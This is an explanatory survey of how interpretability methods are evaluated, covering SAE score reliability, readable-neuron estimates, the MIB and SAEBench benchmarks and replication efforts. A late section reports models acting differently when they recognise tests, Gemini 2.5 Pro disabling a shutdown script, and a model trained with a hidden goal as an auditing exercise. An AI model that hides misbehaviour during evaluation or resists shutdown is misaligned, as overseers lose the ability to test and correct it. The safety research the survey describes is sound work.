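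A feature's score can vary between draws even when its description doesn't. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote exactly the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", in three of the five draws, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Comparing the descriptions for similarity would not have revealed this variation.

### Pipeline against architecture

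Van der Ben and colleagues' main conclusion is that the procedure affects scores more than the type of SAE does. They divided the variation in scores between the five things they had changed. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the type of SAE for 2%. For detection, the corpus accounted for 60% and the type of SAE for 1%. The largest share for the type of SAE was 15%, for detection on Apertus. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text has somewhat different ones, such as 59% for the draw in the first case, but they support the same conclusion.)

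The comparison is less fair than it looks. Different SAEs have different features, so the type of SAE can only show up as a difference between average scores. The shares for the procedure seem to include individual features moving up and down as well. Average detection scores on the four corpora differ by at most 0.033, which is far too little to explain a share of 60%. A more even comparison looks only at averages. This table shows the gap between the highest and lowest average score on Pythia, calculated from the averages that van der Ben and colleagues report:

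| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.138 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.007 |
| Draw | 0.646 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.321 |
| Explainer | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Wording | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.032 |
| Type of SAE | 0.154 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

By this measure, the type of SAE affects simulation scores about as much as the corpus does, and it affects most scores more than the explainer or the wording does. Only the draw has a much larger effect than the type of SAE, and only on simulation and purity scores.

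That effect is suspiciously large. If each feature got its own random passages, an average over 239 features should vary by only about 0.02 between draws. Yet the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, and the same draws were high and low on both models:

| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

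The two models share no features, so something in the procedure must have pushed all the scores up or down together. Each draw may have taken the same positions from every feature's ranked list of 100 passages. If so, much of the instability comes from a fixable detail of the software.

Comparing scores across papers is still risky, and the best evidence for this may be an unplanned comparison on Apertus. In one experiment, the average simulation score was 0.51 for the BatchTopK SAE and 0.68 for the Matryoshka SAE. In the experiment that compared explainers, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.67 with the same corpus, explainer and scorer, nearly the same as the Matryoshka score. The two experiments probably included different features, since some features had fewer than ten active passages. If the two BatchTopK scores appeared in separate papers, a reader would mistake them for a difference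 between two SAEs.

Which method scored highest also depended on the model and the measure. The standard SAE had the highest average simulation score on Pythia, and Matryoshka had the highest on Apertus. BatchTopK scored highest for detection on Apertus.

### The ten most readable features

Someone who wants to steer a model or inspect a few features by hand needs to know which features to pick, and an average over all features doesn't help with that. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared lists of the top ten features from different runs. They divided the Jaccard index of two lists by the value expected for random lists, which for the top $k$ of $N$ features is

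$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{k}{2N - k}$$

They call this ratio lift, and a lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones would. For simulation, the lift between draws was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. Two random top-ten lists from 239 features share fewer than one feature on average, so a second draw gave an almost entirely new list. The shared shift in scores doesn't explain this, because raising or lowering every score equally leaves their order unchanged.

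Paraphrasing the description changed the list much less. For detection on Pythia, the lift was 42.9, which means nine of the ten features were shared. Switching the explainer gave a lift of only 2.6, or about one shared feature, even though the ICC for the same comparison was fairly high at 0.75.

Ties may explain that contradiction. With ten active and ten random passages and yes-or-no answers, a detection score can only be a multiple of 0.05. Every detection score that van der Ben and colleagues report for an individual feature is 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. If dozens of features share the top score, a list of the best ten is partly arbitrary, and testing each feature on more passages would reduce the ties.

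The study used one scorer, one layer per model and at most 267 features per condition, and van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that their results generalise beyond that. They tested whether scores are repeatable, but not whether a high score means that somebody has understood the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues found well-described features in a GPT-2 with random weights, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

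### What 1.7% meant in 2023

The best-known estimate of how readable neurons are comes from scores like these. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half the variance in activity for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. Capturing more than half the variance requires a correlation above about 0.71, because the share explained is the square of the correlation.

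The figure depends heavily on the threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reports that about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8. A slightly stricter threshold therefore cuts the share of neurons counted as readable to a fifth.

The score also depends on the explainer. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that average scores rose with the explainer's capability, but that GPT-4 still gave worse explanations than people did. Scores also rose when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples and revised its first explanation. So 1.7% is best read as the share of neurons that GPT-4 could explain well in 2023. Many of the rest might have had a clear meaning that it missed.

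Many researchers nevertheless took the low figure as evidence of polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis was meant to explain this tendency.

### What 90% means in 2026

Cammarata, who now works at the American AI company Goodfire, disputes the evidence he helped to produce. He published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on 15 October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main estimate, which is based on "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, a large open language model. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

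Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on finding what the examples that activate a neuron have in common. His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes, though researchers had long treated it as an arbitrary mixture. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

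The pattern is less obvious in other neurons. One language neuron first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth into related areas recursive generalization, and finds it much less worrying than a network that packs unrelated concepts together. Another neuron responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. These inputs seemed unrelated until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

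These examples show how the same neuron can fail a 2023 test and pass a 2026 one. A simulation based on the description "text containing iy" would predict no activity on "do it yourself", so the description would score lower. The newer criterion treats the neuron's response to that phrase as an extension of its one main function.

### Two figures that are not one series

Mowshowitz warns that the change from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, and a third figure helps show why. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the network from the 2023 study, and Hindustan Times reports his estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

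| | 2023 | 2026, older network | 2026, newer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | all 307,200 neurons | 500 random neurons | neuron poles |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Cammarata with current AI tools | better tools and newer models |
| Criterion | description captures over half the variance | one main meaning | one main job, small related offshoots allowed |
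| Share | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the jump from 1.7% to 70% must come from changes in the explainer and the criterion. Random error for a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the jump. A difference between the two networks could account for at most the remaining 20 points, and only if Cammarata applied the same criterion to both.

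The unit of counting may have changed as well. A pole is presumably one of the two directions, positive and negative, in which a neuron's activity can move. If a neuron responds to dates in one direction and to French in the other, an audit of poles would count two poles, each with a single clear meaning. An audit of poles can therefore give a higher share of readable units than an audit of whole neurons in the same network.

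Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. If an auditor may include anything related to a neuron's main job, the result depends a lot on how hard the auditor looks for a relation, since an ingenious auditor could find several connections even between cats and cars.

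Cammarata could reply that some of his descriptions make predictions. "Pointed shapes" implies that the neuron should respond to a fox's face and not to a snail's shell, while "cats and cars" implies neither. This is a good test if he settled on the description before looking at those images. He also argues that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", because it means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. But the claim that a neuron has one meaning also depends on the observer, since it means somebody has found an explanation they consider good enough.

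According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can do something different in combination. Even with a better criterion, the share of neurons with one main function is therefore a poor measure of how well anyone understands the network.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of language models preliminary. When the essay came out, he had not yet published the technical companion paper he had promised. Without it, other researchers can't check how the audit chose neurons, who judged them, or whether two judges would agree. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon nevertheless suggested that people may remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history.

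### Making the next figure comparable

The 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL would be a good place to start, because OpenAI released GPT-4's descriptions of every neuron in that network, along with scoring code. Researchers could score the old and new descriptions with the same simulation test. If the new descriptions explained more than half the variance for most of the 500, the improvement would be real and due to better tools. Researchers could also ask Cammarata's auditors to judge the neurons using only the 2023 descriptions. If most of those passed too, the looser criterion would explain much of the jump.

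Both tests need a baseline for how often auditors find an explanation when there is nothing to explain. One option is to audit a copy of the network with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for SAE features. Another is to mix the top examples of several unrelated neurons and ask an auditor who doesn't know they are mixed to identify one main job. If auditors found one for half of the mixtures, an estimate of 90% would mean much less. This would test Nanda's objection directly.

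If the explainer model changes from one year to the next, improvements in the explainer will look like improvements in the networks. But researchers will want to use the best model they have. Whenever they switch explainers, they could score a fixed set of neurons with both and report how much of the change in scores came from the switch. Statisticians do something similar with price indices when the goods people buy change, pricing the old and new baskets for the same period. Publishing the full distribution of scores would also help, because readers could then apply a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8 themselves.

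The automated part of this would take about half a day for 500 neurons, at the rate of Van der Ben and colleagues' experiment with five draws. That experiment took six hours and about 6,000 calls to a language model to score 239 features on all four measures. Having people judge whether each neuron has one main function would take longer, particularly with two judges per neuron to measure how often they agree.

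## Shared benchmarks for comparing methods

A shared benchmark fixes in advance, for everyone, the kind of choices that differed between the 2023 and 2026 figures for readable neurons. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) for two common problems, finding the circuit behind a behaviour and finding where a network's activity represents a particular variable. Until then, most researchers had tested a new method for finding circuits on one or two tasks and models, with measures they chose themselves.

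### Tasks, models and a private test set

MIB has four main tasks: the Mary-and-John task, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour where the question itself gives the answer, and grade-school science questions split into easy and hard. Researchers had already studied the first two heavily. Mueller and colleagues added the other two because hardly anyone had studied them, and because methods that everyone tunes on the same tasks may improve only on those tasks.

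The four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Looking for a mechanism makes little sense if the model can't do the task. GPT-2 small answers 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences correctly but only 6% of the colour questions and none of the additions, so it is used only for the Mary-and-John task. That leaves 11 combinations of model and task for circuit searches.

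Mueller and colleagues also specified which corrupted version of each input to use, because that choice partly defines the task. Entrants upload their circuits or features, and a program scores them on a private test set. For the Mary-and-John task, that set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

### Scoring a circuit search at many sizes

A circuit's faithfulness in MIB is

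$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the corrupted input. $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every connection corrupted. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model.

Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare search methods without letting the choice of threshold decide the result. So they ask each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. They then compute two scores from the curve, where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit:

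$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A simplified example with four sizes shows how they can disagree:

| | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.31 |
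| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

Method A selects the parts that push hardest towards the right answer and leaves out those that push against it, so its circuits outperform the full model and it scores better on CPR. Method B's circuits behave more like the model, so it scores better on CMD. Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier studies mixed up these two goals, calling both faithfulness. CMD is the better guide for explaining what a model does. The best CPR for Gemma 2 on the Mary-and-John task was 3.20, so, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as Gemma does.

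Small circuits have little weight in either score because sizes below 10% cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis. If one method needs 1% of the connections to match the model and another needs 10%, their CMD scores would differ by only about 0.07. A search that recovers nothing until it includes the whole network scores 0.75, roughly what random circuits got.

### Which circuit searches did best

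The table gives CMD for selected methods and combinations. The last column comes from a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to solve the Mary-and-John task with a circuit they had chosen. It shows the chance that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so higher is better in that column and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, colours | Llama, hard science | Known circuit |
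|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, steps in the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps in the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

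Mask optimisation trains an adjustable switch for every connection to preserve the model's behaviour with as few open switches as possible. It and the gradient-based attribution methods, EAP and EAP-IG, were the top methods on the circuit track, and EAP-IG with steps in the input did best on average. Information flow routes, which compares one component's output with the next one's input without intervening on the model, did much worse.

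Surprisingly, EAP beat exact patching on Qwen, even though EAP only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Interchangeable connections, like those Makou and colleagues found in Pythia, would cause this second problem.

Mueller and colleagues take the clear gaps between methods in their benchmark, MIB, as evidence of real progress in the field. For attribution methods, the evidence is good but uneven. Replacing EAP with EAP-IG cut the distance between the circuit and the full model from 0.15 to 0.02 on Qwen's name task, but plain EAP did better than both versions of EAP-IG on Llama's hard science questions. The ranking changes again on the model whose circuit is known, where the method with the best average on the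 language models ties with information flow routes, one of the worst. MIB's results don't include ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, although Makou and colleagues found it far ahead of EAP-IG in the larger Pythia models under their stricter test.

### Finding where a variable is represented

In MIB's second track, researchers start from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes, written as a small program with named variables. For addition, one variable is the carried 1. If a model stores the carry in certain features, copying those features from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25, which has one, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

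Methods differ in how they choose what to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions until swapping along them gives the predicted answers. Three others train a mask to select from ready-made units, which are either the entries of the activity vector, its principal components (the directions along which it varies most), or the features of a published SAE. The crudest method copies the whole vector. The table shows the average percentage of successful swaps across layers.

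| Variable | DAS | Plain entries | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, easy science, Gemma | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Position of the answer, easy science, Gemma | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the answer, colours, Llama | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Carried 1, Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The continent row comes from RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that MIB includes in this track. RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact about a city without changing the others.

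DAS had an advantage because it was the only method that learned its features from the hypothesis, and it was trained to optimise the score the benchmark reports. Mueller and colleagues use it as an upper reference point for the unsupervised methods. Comparing plain entries with SAE features is fairer because both used the same kind of mask. SAE features had the lower average in all 16 cases where Mueller and colleagues tried both, though on RAVEL the gap was at most four points.

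They call the plain entries neurons, but these are mostly coordinates of the residual stream, which has no natural axes. The neurons that Cammarata later audited are different units, so the result is not evidence for or against the claim that most of the audited neurons have one main function.

The ranking here too depends on how scores are summarized. On the science answers in Gemma, DAS scores higher than the whole vector on average (88 to 63), but the whole vector scores higher when each method is judged by its best layer (100 to 94). Low scores are also hard to interpret. Every method did poorly at finding the carried 1 when models add numbers, with results at chance for Gemma. The methods may have missed this variable, or the models may add without using it.

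### What the first outside entries achieved

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran a contest on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods in total, eight of them for finding circuits.

One team averaged the scores from several existing circuit searches. Its best average reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG with steps in the input. But the team submitted results for only 3 of the 11 model-task combinations.

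A second team resampled the training data, as Méloux and colleagues did, and used the variation between runs to improve its circuits. EAP-IG gave some connections a positive score in one sample and a negative score in another. The team discarded those connections, then chose among the rest with a fixed quota for positive scores and an optimisation procedure. Compared with EAP-IG with steps in the input, this method had a better CPR on seven of nine combinations. Its CMD was better on three, equal on three and worse on three, and was clearly worse on Llama's colour questions (0.45 against 0.14).

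The third team scored whole paths from input to output. On the Mary-and-John task, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 small, the field's favourite model, but 0.57 for Qwen, which is closer to the score of random circuits than to those of the better methods. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" among the circuit methods because the ranking depends on the metric. They also note that nobody measured how long each method takes to run.

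In the variable track, one team added a non-linear function to DAS during training. On Llama, this raised the share of successful swaps for a city's continent from 75% to 84%, and for its country from 58% to 70%. It didn't help with the carried 1 (53% against 54%). A version with an extra network layer did about as well. Arad and colleagues warn that methods this flexible can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't use, because the added components can learn the variable themselves. An obvious control is to run the same method on a model with random weights, where a high score would have to come from the method.

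The contest used MIB's own tasks. Its private test set checks whether a method works on unseen examples, but not whether it works on a new kind of behaviour. A method could improve on all 11 combinations without being any better at explaining other tasks.

### Networks built around a known circuit

The most direct way to check a circuit search is to run it on a network whose circuit researchers already know. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) supplies 86 small networks of this kind. Of these, 85 are based on transformers built with Tracr, a tool that translates a program directly into a transformer's weights. Most of those weights are zero, which makes a Tracr transformer very different from a trained network, so the team used each one as a blueprint and trained a new, more ordinary network to follow it. The last network follows a simplified version of the Mary-and-John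 circuit.

The training has three goals:

1. The new network must give the right answers.
2. Each part of the blueprint has a counterpart in the new network. When the researchers swap the activity of both parts with activity from another input, the two networks must still agree.
3. When they swap the activity of a part that has no counterpart, the answer must not change.

Gupta and colleagues added the third goal. Without it, parts outside the intended circuit still affected the answers, so the supposed true circuit was incomplete.

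They tested whether five search methods rank the true connections above the others on 16 of these networks. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, an early form of mask optimisation. Earlier tests had shown no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but those tests relied largely on circuits worked out by hand, like the one by Wang and colleagues, and such circuits may be incomplete.

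Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny and that each performs a single algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. They still call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks won't succeed on large ones. Their own results cast doubt on this. Plain EAP, which relies on slopes, did poorly on these networks, possibly because training left them with unusually small slopes, but it came close to the leading methods on MIB's language models. A method may therefore fail on a constructed network because of how the network was built.

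Even here, the correct circuit also depends on the intervention. When Gupta and colleagues set activity to zero instead of swapping it, parts outside the circuit affected the output, although they point out that many researchers distrust zeroing.

### Does better reconstruction make a more useful SAE?

For years, most people who proposed a new type of SAE defended it with one plot, which showed how accurately it rebuilds the model's activity for a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, asked whether that plot predicts anything a user would care about. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and measured each in eight ways. One is reconstruction and another is an autointerpretability score. The other six are:

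- **Sparse probing:** how well one or a few features can detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a text.
- **Absorption:** how often a general feature has arbitrary gaps, such as a feature for words starting with S that misses some of them because a more specific feature has taken over.
- **RAVEL:** the test of facts about cities that MIB also uses.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing features removes dangerous biological knowledge without harming other abilities.
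- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether deleting a few features cures a classifier of a bias, such as using gender to guess profession.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether deleting the features for one class harms the detection of that class and no other.

SAEBench found that the traditional plot of reconstruction quality against sparsity did not reliably predict performance on other measures. With fewer than 100 active features per token, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best, and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features at the same time, came fifth out of seven. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Their advantage grew with dictionary size, while most other types got worse at separating concepts. The SCR advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M,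 perhaps because a small model represents concepts such as professions only weakly.

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight measures into one score. Users want different things, the measures differ in scale and noise, and any weighting would be arbitrary. Reporting them separately avoids the false precision of a single ranking, but it also lets researchers who propose a new SAE nearly always point to some measure on which it does best.

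### An audit of the benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, tested whether its measures are reliable. Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about $3.93\,s$ before the gap is likely to be real.

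| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last measure, two SAEs must differ by almost the whole average score to be reliably told apart. Karvonen and colleagues required every measure to be deterministic and reproducible, but a program with a fixed seed can meet that requirement even if its scores are unstable.

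Chanin then measured SAEs throughout training. With 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would mean that the SAEs got worse as they learned. In the final test, Chanin used artificial activity made from 16,384 known features to compute how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered them. Sparse probing scores agreed fairly well with actual recovery. TPP scores with ten features deleted had no correlation with it (−0.03). SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ten features deleted but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten deleted, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

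Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs led. Sparse probing and RAVEL did better in the audit, though one of RAVEL's two components was noisy. Chanin did not audit absorption because it diagnoses one particular fault. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025, but some of the evidence still holds.

The audit is most worrying for small improvements. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The differences between variants were clearly larger than chance on only 7 of 34 measures, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including SCR with ten features deleted, each seed produced a different winner. Someone who ran the benchmark once would have published a winner that depended on the seed, and other researchers might have built on it. Chanin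 argues that SAE research advances by accumulating small gains, which the present measures can't reliably detect.

Fairly ordinary changes may be enough to fix the benchmarks. The best measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five and fitted the classifiers more carefully.

### Objections to ranking methods by score

Mueller and colleagues write that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important", and theirs is a claim that location is important. A perfect score in the circuit track shows that a method finds the connections a model needs, but not what those connections compute, so it couldn't have settled the dispute over the permutation network. The variable track comes closer to showing this, since each entry tests a stated hypothesis, but the organisers wrote the hypotheses.

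The second worry is that researchers will tune their methods to the benchmark. MIB guards against this with a private test set, two tasks that researchers had rarely studied, and a plan to keep adding models and tasks. The private test set prevents entrants from memorising answers, but only new tasks can reveal that methods have been tuned to the four old ones.

The third objection is that a single score can hide instability, and this applies to MIB. Its main tables give one figure for each method and combination, with no range, and the leading methods often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 on CMD. The score also doesn't depend on whether a method finds the same circuit twice, so a method that returned a different but equally faithful circuit on every run could top the leaderboard. In principle, this would be easy to fix. Entrants could submit circuits from several samples of the training data,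 and the leaderboard could show the circuits' overlap and the spread of their scores next to the average.

### Practical tasks and simple baselines

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team rejected much of this approach to measuring progress in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction and sparsity of SAEs, and concluded that it had learned little from this work. It was unclear what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant, or how low it had to be. The team learned more from trying SAEs on practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team judged SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the field's investment, so it made them a lower priority.

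They now recommend that researchers start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This simple technique was more effective than complex ones, and SAEs, which the field had spent years on,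 did not beat it.

In another case, DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its reasoning and, without needing to look inside the model, found that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they wrote in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

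A practical test can show that an entire family of methods, such as SAEs, is unnecessary for a job, which neither MIB nor SAEBench can do. SAEBench compares SAEs with one another, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks.

Critics reply that judging methods against baselines selects for the wrong thing. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's insides but are compared with methods that skip it. The work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, whether or not anyone understood the model better. One commenter on the DeepMind essay added that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team concedes that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes that too many already do. Lindsey finds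 objective tasks helpful as a final check but not as a guide during the research.

Researchers can also tune methods to proxy tasks, as they can to benchmarks. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would pass a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies more carefully. Because each project picks its own proxy task, two successful projects may have no common scale. MIB provides a common scale, but its link to any practical purpose is uncertain.

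A test that the DeepMind essay cites partly avoids both problems. Marks and others trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. The correct answer is known, the task resembles what a safety auditor would have to do, and the test can compare any methods, including talking to the model. However, a planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that emerged in ordinary training.

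## Rerunning published interpretability studies

Benchmarks and practical tasks test methods. To check a finding that researchers have already published, somebody has to run the study again.

Rerunning published studies should be easier in interpretability than in most sciences. Tan, in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field a "dream problem" for AI agents that do research, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and interventions can test many claims directly. Yet reruns are rare. According to *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founding document of a replication team at the University of Chicago, nobody had ever set out to verify empirical AI safety papers systematically.

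### Credit, time and missing code

The team's founder blames incentives. Authors want to present their successes, and outsiders seldom study a paper closely enough to find its limitations. An author with 50 papers can't reasonably answer every critique of them. The compute for even a minimal rerun of a more ambitious study can cost thousands of dollars, which is one reason the team hires people instead of offering bounties.

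Reruns also take time, as Stander and colleagues found with the permutation networks. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had experts go through ten published repositories (the code and data that accompany a paper) with a checklist, which took an average of 3.35 hours per repository. One repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another had a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing closing brace.

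Users of the forum LessWrong disagree about how much the lack of reruns matters. In *zroe1's Shortform*, the thread that led to the Chicago team, one participant said they had set up the code of many safety papers and contacted the authors whenever the results didn't reproduce, but had noticed no particular pattern. Commenters on the team's founding document suspected that AI companies already test techniques internally before adopting them, and that important findings attract critics anyway. One asked for a recent example in which an early replication would have saved other researchers much effort.

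The founder replied that companies don't publish such tests, and that critics who wait for a finding to become important respond only after others have built on it. The founder cited a Redwood Research project on adversarial training, whose team later acknowledged that parts of their write-up were misleading. This is a weak example because the team corrected the record themselves. The dispute over the permutation networks is a better example, although it isn't clear how much other work had relied on the findings that failed to replicate.

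### Second Look's first summer

The Chicago team, Second Look Research, held its first fellowship from 15 June to 22 August 2026. *Second Look Program Lead*, a job advertisement from the university's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), describes a plan for seven fellows to replicate 10 to 15 prominent papers. The team prioritizes papers that shape how people talk about AI safety, that other research depends on, or that seem unlikely to hold up. It also considers cost and how recent the paper is.

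The team writes the experiment from scratch, exactly as the paper describes it, because running the original code would repeat its bugs. They then look for anything odd. The founder considers a failed rerun as dubious as the original paper, since the replicator may have made the mistake. The founder expected most reruns to find that everything works apart from a minor issue or two.

The first results fit that expectation. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeated a Google study of when models' written reasoning conceals what influenced their answers. The main effect held for 11 models from six families, though its size ranged from 0.03 to 0.38. Second Look also reproduced the three main claims of a toy-network study by Stevinson and others, which traces adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network) to interference between features in superposition.

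Rerunning a study on a newer model can give the opposite result without discrediting the original. Earlier researchers had found that models released before 2024 could not use filler tokens, meaningless text before the answer, to do extra computation. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without written reasoning. The old finding can still be true of the old models, and together the results show roughly when the ability appeared.

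### Three reruns of one experiment

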